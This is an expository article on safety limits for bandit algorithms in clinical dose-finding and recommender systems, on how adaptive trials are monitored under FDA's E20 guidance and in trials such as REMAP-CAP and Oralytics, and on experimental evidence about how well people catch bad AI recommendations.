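Limits of this kind matter most directly in dose-finding trials. Investigators typically test between three and ten doses, according to *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (2019), and look for the one whose rate of severe side effects is closest to a target, usually between 20% and 35%. That dose's rate can be above the target. If the target is 30% and two doses cause severe side effects in 10% and 35% of patients, the second is the "maximum tolerated dose".

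Dose-finding trials usually protect patients by starting at a low dose and moving up in steps. The design in *Precision Dose-Finding Design for Phase I Oncology Trials by Integrating Pharmacology Data* (2025) starts at the lowest dose, excludes doses that look unsafe, and ends the trial if none looks safe. In simulations for *U-DESPE* (2025), the trial enrols patients in groups of three, cannot skip a dose when escalating, and excludes any dose with at least a 25% probability that its toxicity rate exceeds 33%.

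That last rule can be strict. In a simplified version that starts from a uniform prior and looks at one dose at a time, one severe reaction in three patients puts the probability that the dose is too toxic at 60%, and one in six puts it at 27%. The rule bars the dose in both cases, while the 3+3 design would accept one in six. If none of three patients has a severe reaction, the probability is 20% and the dose stays available, but a dose that causes severe reactions in 40% of patients would produce that result 22% of the time.

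In *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2020) treat dose allocation as a bandit problem. Their algorithm keeps a list of doses that are probably safe and chooses among them by a UCB rule for effectiveness. They prove a bound on the expected number of patients who get an unsafe dose. The bound does not grow with the size of the trial, but it grows as a dose's toxicity gets closer to the limit, and in a small trial it could exceed the number of patients.

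Two features would worry an ethics committee. The algorithm begins by trying every dose once, including the highest, before it has any evidence on toxicity. Its formal limit also applies to average toxicity across the trial, so if half the patients got a dose that harms 10% and half got one that harms 50%, the average would be an acceptable 30%. The list of safe doses makes this less likely later in the trial, provided the assumed curve relating dose to toxicity is right.

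### A minimum for each user's expected reward

Lawyers and trustees have a fiduciary duty to act in their clients' interests. In *Fiduciary Bandits*, Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2019) study how much a recommender could explore under a version of that duty. The full duty would require the system always to recommend the option that currently looks best, so it would rarely learn anything. They instead require each user's expected reward to be at least as high as that of the default option, which the user would have chosen without the system.

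In the paper's example, three options have unknown rewards: the first is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 30, the second from 0 to 20 and the third from 0 to 10. Their expected rewards are 15, 10 and 5, so the first option is the default and goes to the first user. The algorithm's next step depends on that option's actual reward.

- If it is above 10, the system can never explore, because both alternatives have lower expected rewards.
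- If it is 5 or less, the system can try either alternative.
- If it is 8, the system can try the second option freely but the third only as part of a lottery. Giving the second with probability 0.6 and the third with probability 0.4 has an expected reward of exactly $0.6\times10 + 0.4\times5 = 8$.

Unlike a limit on the total, this rule does not let gains for one user offset losses for another. But it protects only a user's expected reward before the lottery is drawn. A user who draws the third option can expect 5, although the default would have given them 8. The rule also compares the lottery with the default rather than with the best known option. If the second option turns out to be worth 20, the system can give the next user the third option with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2, because that lottery still has an expected reward of 8.

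Bahar and colleagues also define a stricter version, in which every option the system recommends must itself have an expected reward at least equal to the default's. This version rules out such lotteries, so if the default is worth 8, the system would never try the third option.

Both guarantees assume that rewards are fixed, so one trial reveals an option's value for everyone. They also assume that the system starts with the correct probability of each possible value. Neither assumption fits a treatment that works for some patients and not others, or a video that harms only vulnerable viewers. To protect those patients and viewers, the system would need a separate estimate for each person.

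### Introducing new items over a few deployments

Kiyohara and colleagues study a recommender that has records on its current items but none on new ones. Their cautious method barely recommended the new items, so they introduce them over several deployments and allow more exploration if earlier deployments have gone well.

Before each deployment, the method uses past records to calculate a cautious estimate of the new policy's reward. The average of this estimate and the measured rewards from earlier deployments must stay above a limit, which was 95% of the existing system's reward in the experiments.

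Kiyohara and colleagues tested this on a public dataset in which the system assigns labels to documents. Of the 10,000 labels, 2,000 were new to the system. The table shows results from 30 runs each for a weak and a strong existing system, with rewards measured relative to that existing system.

| Method | Reward, weak system | New items chosen | Reward, strong system | New items chosen | Runs below the limit (weak, strong) |
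|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety limit | 0.84 | 16.7% | 0.56 | 13.1% | 30, 30 |
| Existing system plus 5% random new items | 0.99 | 5.0% | 0.98 | 5.0% | 0, 0 |
| Safe method, one deployment | 1.09 | 9.1% | 1.04 | 1.1% | 0, 0 |
| Safe method, two deployments | 1.06 | 10.0% | 1.03 | 1.1% | 0, 0 |
| Safe method, five deployments | 1.03 | 10.8% | 0.97 | 2.4% | 0, 2 |

When the existing system was weak, the safe method found better choices and introduced more new items. Its advantage is less clear with a strong system, which is closer to what an established platform has. Even after five deployments, it had introduced only half as many new items as picking them at random 5% of the time, and two of its 30 runs fell below the limit. Random picking never fell below the limit and earned about the same reward.

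The rule also allows later deployments to be much worse than earlier ones. The experiment capped the reward credited to each deployment at 1.05. After one deployment at that level, the next could fall to $2\times0.95 - 1.05 = 0.85$ and still meet the required average. After four such deployments, the fifth could fall to 0.55, so its users would get little more than half the usual reward.

### Measured harm and a safe starting point

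Limits on results protect people only from harm that the system measures. In the earlier example of the two videos, suppose B is the baseline and clicks are the reward. Switching everyone to A satisfies the limit because clicks rise by 20%, even though distress rises sixfold.

If users under-report distress, a separate limit on it would have the same weakness as a penalty. Suppose A has 12 cases of distress per 1,000 viewers but only 3 are reported. A limit of 5 per 1,000 would then let the algorithm show A to everyone.

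The methods also need a safe starting point. In a trial, this may be standard treatment or a low dose supported by laboratory and animal studies. In a recommender, it is usually the existing system, which the company knows is profitable but may not have shown to be safe. If 15% of a child's feed is harmful, as on some of the YouTube test accounts, a limit that compares each new policy with that feed would allow the new policy to show just as much harmful content.

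A baseline can also go out of date. If a hospital's patients become sicker, the old success rate sets a minimum that even the standard treatment can no longer meet. If care improves, a new treatment can meet the old minimum while doing worse than current practice.

### The cost in slower learning

A tighter limit leaves less room for exploration. In the conservative bandit example, an allowance of 10% requires nine people on the baseline for each person on an untested option, and an allowance of 1% requires 99. This ratio can fall only once the algorithm can be confident that the new option succeeds at least some of the time. With the simplest confidence interval that Wu and colleagues suggest, set at 95% for one new option, the algorithm must try the option about 90 times to reach that confidence, even if the option succeeds 60% of the time.

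Under a 10% allowance, a large platform can try a new option 90 times with only 900 users. A clinical trial with the typical 245 patients could give the new treatment to just 24 of them under the same allowance, and to two under a 1% allowance. Both numbers are too small to show whether the treatment works.

Some of this loss is unavoidable. Wu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that respects such a limit incurs extra regret roughly proportional to the number of new options divided by the allowance. Their method comes close to that minimum. A simpler method, which builds up the whole budget before exploring, does much worse.

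Safety limits on every choice can increase regret even more. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, study an algorithm that starts with a small set of options that are safe even in the worst case and expands it as it learns. If the best safe option is inside the limit by a margin the algorithm knows, their bound on regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of people. If that option is exactly at the limit, the bound grows roughly with the two-thirds power. For a million people, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is 1,000 in the first case and 10,000 in the second. The second case is likely to be common in medicine, because when a drug's benefit and toxicity both rise with the dose, the best permitted dose is at the limit.

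Even these figures leave out part of the loss, because Amani et al. and Dragazis and Pacchiano measure regret against the best option that the limit allows. If the limit rules out a dose that would have cured more patients, the lost cures do not count as regret.

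## Supervising an adaptive trial while it runs

Designers set an algorithm's limits before the first patient enrols, so those limits cannot allow for a side effect that nobody expected. Someone has to watch the results as they arrive and be able to intervene. In most large drug trials, an independent monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians does this.

FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) gives the most detailed recent guidance on how such a committee should work in an adaptive trial. It is the US drug regulator's edition of a draft international guideline that regulators and drug companies wrote together through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The guideline mainly covers trials meant to confirm that a treatment works.

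### What the committee sees and can recommend

Under E20, only the committee and a few others see efficacy and safety results for each treatment group. A separate team of statisticians, ideally from outside the company running the trial (the *sponsor*), analyses the data and writes confidential reports for the committee. Committee members have no other role in the trial, and at least one must be a statistician who understands the adaptive design. A charter sets out when they meet, what each report contains and how they pass on their advice.

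Committees usually meet around the planned interim analyses and can call extra meetings if a safety problem arises. They can recommend that the trial continue unchanged, stop, drop a treatment or make another change that the protocol allows. The sponsor makes the final decision through staff who are separate from the trial team. These staff normally do not see the results, but the committee can show them the key figures if it advises stopping.

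The committee also needs a rule for how strong an early result must be to stop the trial. Suppose it tests for a difference at the usual 5% level at five evenly spaced meetings and stops at the first significant result. If the treatments are equally good, it will wrongly declare a difference in about 14% of trials, because each test is another opportunity for a false positive. The committee could bring that figure down to 5% by stopping only for differences that chance would produce less than 1.6% of the time at any one meeting.

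Stopping early also makes it easier to miss a rare side effect. A side effect that harms one patient in 100 has a 5% chance of not appearing among 300 patients on the new treatment, but a 22% chance among 150. E20 therefore advises sponsors to schedule the first analysis late enough to give a fair picture of the risks.

### Why the interim results stay secret

The committee can protect patients because it knows how each treatment is doing, but if doctors and patients learn this too, it can spoil the trial. Suppose a new drug raises the success rate from 25% to 35%, but the early results happen to look poor and patients hear about them. If a fifth of the patients on the drug stop taking it and then do no better than the control group, the observed difference shrinks from ten points to eight. A trial that needed 654 patients to detect the difference reliably would then need about 1,000. Fewer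 new patients may also want to join. E20 describes such changes in behaviour as "difficult to predict and impossible to adjust for".

A leak can also create a time trend. A doctor who hears that treatment B is ahead might delay enrolling the sickest patients until they are more likely to be assigned B. Sicker patients would then enter the trial later and mostly get B, which would make B look worse than it is.

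Adaptive allocation makes it harder to keep interim results secret, because a patient's odds of getting each treatment depend on those results. Under Thompson sampling, anyone who learns these odds also learns how likely each treatment is to be the better one. In an *open-label* trial, staff know which treatment each patient gets. A nurse who has seen 16 of the last 20 patients get B has good reason to suspect that B is ahead. With even odds, at least 16 of 20 patients would get B only about once in 170 times.

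Trialists can reveal less by changing the odds in a few large steps, so that many different results lead to the same odds. If the only options are one to two, even, and two to one, an outsider who works out the current odds may learn which treatment is ahead but not exactly by how much. E20 also allows sponsors to put the details of the rule in a confidential appendix to the committee's charter instead of in the protocol. Trialists still have to tell patients in the consent form that the trial may change as results come in.

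Keeping interim results secret disadvantages patients. Halfway through a trial, the committee may know that the new treatment has a 90% probability of being better, while a patient signing the consent form is told only that nobody is sure. The defence is that such figures are unreliable. If two treatments are equally good, a single look at the data will give one of them a probability of 90% or more about one time in five. Publishing every such result would mislead many doctors. But this defence weakens as evidence builds up, and the committee has to judge when withholding the results becomes unfair to the next patient.

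### What E20 recommends for adaptive randomization

E20 advises caution about response-adaptive randomization, mainly because time trends can cause false positives. An algorithm rewarded for efficacy can also leave too little data on a treatment that many patients would prefer. Suppose drug A works in 40% of patients and causes severe side effects in 25%, while drug B works in 35% and causes them in 5%. An algorithm that counts only successes assigns fewer patients to B, and the trial may end with too few to show how much safer B is.

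One remedy in the draft is to change the odds only once or a few times, then combine the results of each stage with weights fixed in advance. This can keep much of the benefit of a bandit algorithm that updates after every patient. Suppose that in the earlier trial of 200 patients, with success rates of 0.25 and 0.35, the first 100 patients are split evenly and Thompson sampling then sets the odds once for the other 100. On average, about 128 patients get the better treatment, compared with 148 if the odds change continually and 100 if they never change, so a single change keeps nearly 60% of the benefit. The even split also guarantees that at least 50 patients get the better treatment, whereas in the worst 2.5% of ordinary Thompson sampling trials, at most nine do.

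Sponsors should also simulate the trial beforehand and compare it with a simpler design. E20 suggests that estimating the type I error rate may require 100,000 or more runs per scenario. With the 5,000 runs that Villar and colleagues used, an estimate of 5% has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, and 100,000 runs reduce this to 0.14. But no set of simulations can cover every combination of success rates, dropout rates and time trends, so a design that depends on simulations needs more justification. The simulation report should also include examples of individual trials to show how the interim decisions might play out.

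The sponsor has money at stake, so the randomization system should change each patient's odds of getting each drug without involving the sponsor. Any exception needs a compelling reason and a detailed record of who saw which results. Excluding the sponsor can be awkward in practice, because it has to keep the hospitals supplied, and new odds change how much of each drug they need.

### When the committee departs from the plan

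Following a planned rule can be bad for patients. E20 gives the example of a trial that starts with two doses and is due to keep the more effective one after an interim analysis. If both doses work about equally well but the higher one has an unexpected safety problem, the committee should be free to keep the lower one. The draft therefore generally recommends statistical methods that remain valid when the committee departs from the rule.

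A re-randomization test does not meet this standard, because nobody can rerun a committee's judgement. A *combination test* does meet it. Like the batch-by-batch analysis of Zhang and colleagues, it uses a separate test statistic for each stage. Statisticians calculate $Z_1$ from the patients before the interim analysis and $Z_2$ from those after it, then combine them with weights they fixed before the trial:

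$$Z = w_1 Z_1 + w_2 Z_2, \qquad w_1^2 + w_2^2 = 1.$$

If the treatment has no effect, $Z_2$ follows the standard bell curve whatever odds or sample size the committee chose for the second stage, because it chose them before those patients had any results. The combined $Z$ therefore follows the same curve. Suppose $Z_1$ is 1.5, $Z_2$ is 1.6 and the weights are equal. Then $Z = (1.5+1.6)/\sqrt2 \approx 2.19$. This exceeds the usual threshold of 1.96, which applies whether or not the committee followed the planned rule. If the committee chose between several doses, the test must also correct for the extra chances of a false positive.

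This reasoning fails if the committee already knows something about the second-stage results. In a cancer trial that measures survival, many patients enrolled before the interim analysis are still alive at that point, and their later deaths count towards the second stage. If the committee bases its choice partly on how those patients' tumours are responding, it is using early signs of who will die, and the type I error rate can rise. The committee can avoid this by strictly following a rule based only on survival. Alternatively, statisticians can assign each patient to a stage by enrolment date and fix in advance how long they will follow each group.

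E20 also recommends flexibility about stopping a trial for *futility*, meaning that it is unlikely to show a benefit. With a non-binding futility rule, the committee may continue despite a poor interim result. The type I error rate stays within its limit because statisticians set the threshold for success as if the futility rule did not exist. A binding rule allows a slightly easier threshold because it ends some trials that would otherwise have produced a false positive. With that easier threshold, the error rate is sure to stay within its limit only if the committee always obeys the rule.

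These methods keep the final test valid whatever the committee chooses, but they do not ensure that it chooses well. If the committee drops the better dose because of a chance cluster of side effects, the trial will still provide a valid test of the worse one.

### Industry's objections and the status of the guideline

The drug industry generally welcomed the draft, but companies and European industry groups complained that adaptive designs seem to take more effort to justify than non-adaptive ones (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*). ACRO, which represents companies that run trials on behalf of others, was more positive. In comments published by the European Medicines Agency (EMA), it described the lack of an international guideline as a hurdle for innovative research.

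The complaint is partly fair, because a conventional design can also be a poor choice, for example if it keeps giving half the patients a treatment that is clearly failing. But extra justification seems reasonable for response-adaptive randomization, because an ordinary analysis can go badly wrong when outcomes drift. E20 is also less strict about simpler adaptations, and accepts that a carefully planned option to stop early may add very little uncertainty.

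Regulators have not fully agreed on Bayesian methods, which include Thompson sampling. The draft accepts them for guiding changes during a trial if the final analysis still controls the type I error rate. It is more cautious about using them to draw the trial's conclusions, especially if they rely on data from outside the trial.

It is unclear whether ICH adopted the E20 guideline in late 2026. In June, its Assembly adopted an annex on good clinical practice, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*. In November, it adopted a guideline on testing the stability of drugs "among other things", according to GMP Publishing's *ICH*. Neither account lists E20 as adopted, so it is safest to treat it as a draft.

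### Algorithm and committee in REMAP-CAP and I-SPY 2

The pneumonia trial REMAP-CAP enrolled thousands of patients with COVID-19. At each interim analysis, a statistical model updated the probability that each treatment was best, and a computer used these probabilities to set the next patients' odds of receiving each treatment. The protocol defined success in advance as a probability above 99% that a treatment was better than the control. The monitoring committee reviewed the results and told the investigators when a treatment passed that threshold.

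Tocilizumab, a drug that dampens the immune response, reached it in an analysis of patients enrolled up to 28 October 2020. On 19 November, the investigators stopped assigning patients to the control group and kept comparing tocilizumab with other drugs that act on the immune system. They reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that 28% of patients on tocilizumab died in hospital, compared with 36% of the control group.

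That report covered 353 patients on tocilizumab and 402 controls. Changes in the assignment odds can have done little for these patients, because the split was so close to even. Later patients probably benefited much more from the decision to close the control group.

The larger RECOVERY trial in Britain, which did not adapt its randomization odds, later found a smaller difference. Within 28 days, 31% of patients on tocilizumab had died, compared with 35% on usual care. Trials that stop early tend to overstate benefits, which may explain part of the gap between the trials. But RECOVERY included many patients who were not in intensive care, so the results are not directly comparable.

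REMAP-CAP's steering committee also stopped one comparison because of outside evidence, which the algorithm could not have taken into account. In June 2020, the trial was comparing the steroid hydrocortisone with no steroid when RECOVERY announced that a similar drug, dexamethasone, reduced deaths. The committee, which had not seen REMAP-CAP's interim results, stopped enrolment in the comparison the next day. Continuing to withhold steroids would have been hard to defend, but stopping meant that the trial never reached the 99% probability it required to conclude that hydrocortisone helped. The final analysis put that probability at 93% for one dosing plan and 80% for another.

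I-SPY 2 tests new drugs, given with chemotherapy before surgery, in patients with high-risk early breast cancer. The main outcome is a *complete response*, meaning that no invasive cancer remains at surgery. An algorithm adjusts patients' odds of receiving each drug separately for each tumour subtype. A drug "graduates" when its predicted chance of success in a further trial of 300 patients with a particular type of tumour reaches 85%. People choose which drugs enter the trial and watch for harm. They stopped assigning patients to pexidartinib because of liver damage, which tumour response does not measure.

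One of the first treatments to graduate combined the drugs veliparib and carboplatin. In 2016, the investigators estimated that 51% of patients with triple-negative breast cancer, which is hard to treat, had a complete response on the combination, compared with 26% of controls. A later trial also tested carboplatin without veliparib. The complete response rate was 53% with both drugs, 58% with carboplatin alone and 31% with neither, so the combination worked but veliparib added nothing to it.

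I-SPY 2 could not have shown this, however well the algorithm and the committee worked, because no group received carboplatin without veliparib. The people who chose the candidate treatments had not included that option.

### Daily monitoring in Oralytics

In Oralytics, a toothbrushing trial, the algorithm made about 11,000 decisions about prompts, far too many for a committee to review one by one. The team also wanted to avoid adjusting the algorithm during the trial. Trella and colleagues explain that US rules required them to register the design in advance, and that unplanned changes would have made the results harder to replicate. The supervisors' main job was therefore to keep the algorithm running as planned.

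Staff checked daily how many prompts each participant had received and were to contact the engineers if the number was too high or too low. If the software could not compute a participant's schedule, it sent each prompt with a probability of 50%. If new data were missing or garbled, the algorithm did not learn from them. Trella and colleagues sorted possible faults into three levels.

| Level | What is at risk | Example | Response |
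|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Participants' experience or the trial's data | Far too many prompts | Immediate email and urgent repair |
| Yellow | The algorithm's ability to learn or personalise | Sensor data unavailable | Immediate email, less urgent repair |
| Green | The accuracy of later analysis | A failed update | Record it for the analysts |

The main controller was the program that connected the algorithm to the toothbrush data and the phones. As more people joined the trial, the algorithm's software began to exceed the controller's limit on data requests per minute. The controller sent back empty replies, which the software could not read. The software caught this as a yellow fault and emailed the engineers, who fixed it by making the requests more efficient.

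Staff caught the other fault when their dashboard showed that only a small fraction of participants had prompts scheduled on their phones. The algorithm was working properly, but the controller had not waited long enough to receive everyone's schedule and had sent some participants blank ones. Engineers fixed this the next business day.

The software had a red-level check for too few prompts, but it counted the prompts that the algorithm selected, not those that reached the phones, which is probably why it raised no alarm. Trella and colleagues class the fault as green because the analysts needed to know about it. For the participants, though, it was arguably worse than the yellow fault, since those with blank schedules received no prompts.

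The fallbacks proved useful when the algorithm's service went down for two days in November 2023, affecting 23 participants, and for two days in January 2024, affecting 24. Participants' phones kept using the last schedule they had received. Together with smaller faults, such as failures to read the database, these outages affected about 2% of all participant-days. But the system also saved data incorrectly for seven of the 79 participants, and Trella and colleagues had to leave those participants out of their analysis.

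### What this monitoring cannot detect

Such monitoring checks whether the system is working as designed, so it cannot detect an ineffective design. An algorithm that sends the right number of prompts, on time and with the correct probabilities, will pass every check even if the prompts do nothing. Trella and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can validate an online algorithm only after the trial ends.

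Part of the reason is that a week produces too little data. Oralytics had about 25 participants at a time, which meant about 350 decisions a week. Suppose half of these led to a prompt, and brushing times had a standard deviation of 60 seconds. The estimated effect of a prompt from one week's data would then have a margin of error of about 13 seconds, too wide to tell a five-second gain from no gain. Using data from the whole trial, for the 72 participants with usable data, would narrow the margin to just over two seconds.

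An algorithm can also seem to be learning when it is not. During the trial, the algorithm's estimates increasingly suggested that morning prompts helped people who brushed poorly, had received several prompts and had not opened the app the day before. Trella and colleagues later simulated the trial 500 times under the assumption that prompts made no difference in that situation. The simulations produced very similar patterns, so the apparent effect was probably due to chance. Nothing had malfunctioned, so the alerts had no fault to detect.

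A monitoring committee can do more than these checks because it compares groups of patients who received different treatments. But it can judge only the outcomes the trial measures, and only by comparing the treatments the trial includes. If those treatments all cause the same harm, the comparison will not reveal it.

Every participant in Oralytics had the same algorithm. Because it chose prompts partly at random, researchers can estimate whether a prompt improves the next brushing session. But without a control group that didn't use the app, they cannot tell whether using it for ten weeks leaves people better off. The team planned a second phase, a randomized controlled trial, for spring 2025.

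## How well people catch and correct bad choices

The Oralytics team tried not to interfere with individual prompts, but many other systems rely on people to spot and replace bad choices. A person can approve every choice before it takes effect, review a sample afterwards, or step in after an alarm, such as a cluster of complaints. Which of these is practical depends mostly on how many choices the system makes and how fast their effects build up.

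### Volume and delay

If a recommender makes a million recommendations an hour and each check takes 30 seconds, approving them all would require more than 8,300 people working around the clock. Most users would also leave before anyone approved their page. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a contextual bandit that chose stories for MSN's home page. It handled thousands of requests a second, had a target of about ten milliseconds per decision, and switched to a new model every five minutes. In the hour a reviewer might spend checking one model, the system would switch models a dozen times.

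About eight people at a time could check a random one in 1,000 of the million hourly recommendations, and an item that dominates the feed would soon turn up in the sample. But users would keep seeing an unsuitable item until it was removed. If it made up 20% of recommendations and was removed after six hours, users would have seen it 1.2 million times.

The expected number of showings before removal is roughly

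$$E = \frac{1}{q\,d} + r\,h,$$

where $q$ is the share of recommendations that people check, $d$ is the chance that a reviewer recognises the problem, $r$ is the number of showings per hour, and $h$ is the number of hours from recognition to removal. This assumes that reviewers check the sample immediately and that each has an independent chance of recognising the problem. With one check in 1,000 and reviewers who recognise the problem half the time, the first term is 2,000 showings, which this item reaches in 36 seconds. A six-hour delay then adds 1.2 million. Better reviewers would hardly change the total, but cutting the delay to three minutes would reduce it to 12,000.

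Sampling works less well against many rare items. An item shown 100 times an hour also gets about 2,000 showings before anyone recognises it, which takes 20 hours. A thousand such items would together be shown about two million times. If reviewers all miss the same kind of problem, so that $d$ is zero, sampling will not help.

If an alarm requires 50 reports and one viewer in 1,000 reports the dominant item, the alarm will sound after about 50,000 showings, or 15 minutes. If only one in 10,000 reports it, the alarm will take two and a half hours. Software can respond faster than people once there is a signal. Agarwal and colleagues' system continuously estimated how alternative policies would have performed. A website could use it to switch back automatically when a new model did worse than a trusted one, though on MSN "worse" meant fewer clicks.

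In clinical trials, by contrast, a doctor has time to consider every treatment assignment, but the outcome that would show it was a bad choice may not arrive for weeks.

### The Joint Research Centre experiment

Having time to review a choice does not ensure that people will improve it. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports one of the largest experiments on this question. The participants were 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany, who each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a task in which they added numbers or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well.

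About a third of the professionals had no AI advice. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a generic AI that favoured men and Germans. Even when the AI strongly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only 55% of the time. With two applicants in each pair, they would have done so about 50% of the time if they had ignored the advice.

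The professionals would have earned more by following the AI. Bankers with the generic AI chose applicants who repaid 110 points on average, barely more than the 109 without AI, while the applicants it recommended repaid an average of 120. This gap probably overstates the AI's advantage, because the models had learned from the same group of applicants. Still, professionals without AI did no better than random choice, so their own judgement was not a strong reason to reject the advice.

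The reviewers were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the biased one, and did not rate it as fairer. Those who used the biased AI chose Italian applicants less often, and the men among them went from slightly favouring women to favouring men. Human review therefore failed to remove the AI's bias, even though the reviewers often rejected its advice.

This result applies best to a bandit whose options are hard to tell apart by looking, such as two treatments with similar success rates. A reviewer who overrides such choices on instinct may only add noise. The result is weaker evidence about whether a moderator would recognise a video that promotes self-harm, because the danger may be visible. Unlike a bandit, the AI in the experiment also did not learn from the professionals' decisions.

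### Clinicians and wrong advice

An intensive-care experiment came closer to a clinical bandit. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 physicians each treated six simulated patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians examined a mannequin and its charts, chose doses of two treatments, and then saw a recommendation modelled on the output of a reinforcement-learning system. For each patient, they said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

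The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting cases where they asked for a senior opinion. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones. Those decisions were not necessarily mistakes, since nobody knows the best dose for each sepsis patient, but stopping so many safe recommendations would cause problems in routine use. If 10 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, physicians with the same stopping rates would block about eight of those 10 and about 287 of the 990 safe ones.

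The researchers had made the unsafe doses extreme, and the physicians were under no time pressure, so 83% is probably too high an estimate for subtler errors. The setting resembles a dose-finding bandit supervised by a doctor, although a real bandit would sometimes choose an unusual dose to gather data on its effects.

Radiologists did much worse in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

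| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of these cases right. The intensive care physicians had to notice a wildly wrong dose, whereas the radiologists had to disagree with a plausible category. If a bandit performs well for months, people could come to trust it in the same way before patients or background care change and its choices get worse.

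Errors were much less common in a lung pathology trial. According to *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings, and only 12 readings met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong suggestion. Another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found that in about 7% of cases, AI advice caused errors pathologists would otherwise have avoided. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent but seemed to make them more severe, which is a concern whenever reviewers must meet a quota.

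Supporting evidence can make wrong advice harder to resist. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 physicians who answered clinical questions first alone and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model's answer came with a citation that they judged to support it, the physicians adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34% without one, but resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%. Because the physicians themselves rated the citations, other differences between the answers may explain part of the effect. A screen that shows a doctor an allocation probability of 0.95 might be similarly persuasive, but none of these experiments tested that.

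### Clinicians who leave good advice unused

Doctors can also fail to benefit from a system that outperforms them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without access to a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

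This evidence applies only partly to bandits, because those physicians had to consult the model themselves, while a bandit's supervisor sees its choice directly. The intensive care and Joint Research Centre experiments showed people the advice, so they are better evidence that reviewers reject good choices.

When reviewers reject a bandit's good choices, they also slow its learning. They are especially likely to veto exploratory choices, because these often look worse than the alternative. If an algorithm gives a new option to 5% of users and reviewers veto four out of five of those choices, only 1% get it. The algorithm then needs five times as many users to learn the same amount about it.

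### When an expert knows more than the data

Some overrides are valuable because the reviewer knows something that the data do not show. *Beyond Ads* (Henderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. It learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk, which was true in its data only because hospitals treated them quickly and thoroughly. An algorithm that used those predictions to ration urgent care might have put asthma patients at the back of the queue. A doctor could have recognised the mistake without further data.

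Della Penna (2026), in *What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?*, gives a mathematical example of how much a clinician's knowledge can help. Half of all patients recover only on treatment 1, and the other half only on treatment 2. The algorithm cannot tell the two groups apart, so either treatment succeeds half the time. If it instead recommends leaving the decision to a clinician who can tell them apart, every patient recovers.

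The example assumes that the clinician is always right. If the clinician identifies the right treatment with probability $c$, leaving the decision to them helps only when $c$ is above one half. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, people without AI advice chose no better than chance, yet in interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants believed they could judge individual cases better than an AI. A hospital should therefore check whether patients do better when doctors override the algorithm, and in which kinds of cases.

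### How weak review can make failures worse

If an algorithm learns from its reviewers, their mistakes can make its choices worse as well as let errors through. Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures*, argue that small human mistakes can build up into a larger failure of a recommender. People often assess the quality of a recommender's data, and if they misjudge it, the system may make recommendations that look reasonable at first but gradually lead users towards worse ones.

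This could happen with a bandit that allocates restaurant inspections between districts. Henderson and colleagues note that two inspectors can give the same restaurant very different scores. Suppose two districts have equally clean kitchens, but a strict inspector finds violations in 40% of visits in one and a lenient inspector finds them in 20% in the other. A bandit rewarded for finding violations will send most inspections to the strict inspector's district. More data will make the false difference look more certain unless the inspectors sometimes swap districts.

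Kennedy and colleagues argue that errors can accumulate, but they don't test this with an experiment, and one of their main pieces of evidence is weaker than it looks. They cite the Joint Research Centre study as showing that people gave "correct" oversight only about half the time. But the study's 55% figure measures how often professionals followed the AI's strongest advice, which can be good or bad oversight depending on the advice. Their argument is still plausible, but the study does not show how often errors accumulate in recommenders.

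### What overrides do to learning

Even sensible overrides can distort what an algorithm learns if the system records them badly. MSN's editors sometimes locked a story, such as breaking news, into a slot that the algorithm would otherwise have filled. Agarwal and colleagues warn that systems typically record the editors' story with the probability that the algorithm had given to its own pick.

Suppose the algorithm picks option A with probability 0.7 and option B with probability 0.3. A reviewer randomly replaces half of the A picks with B, so users get A with probability 0.35. The true success rates are 40% for A and 30% for B. The system estimates these rates by inverse probability weighting, which divides each success by the recorded probability.

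Out of 1,000 users, 350 get A and 140 of them succeed. Dividing 140 by 0.7, the recorded probability of picking A, gives 200 successes per 1,000, or 20%, which is half the true rate. The other 650 users get B. For 350 of them, the reviewer replaced an A pick with B, but the system still recorded A's probability of 0.7. This raises B's estimated success rate from the true 30% to 45%, so the algorithm would now favour B, the worse option.

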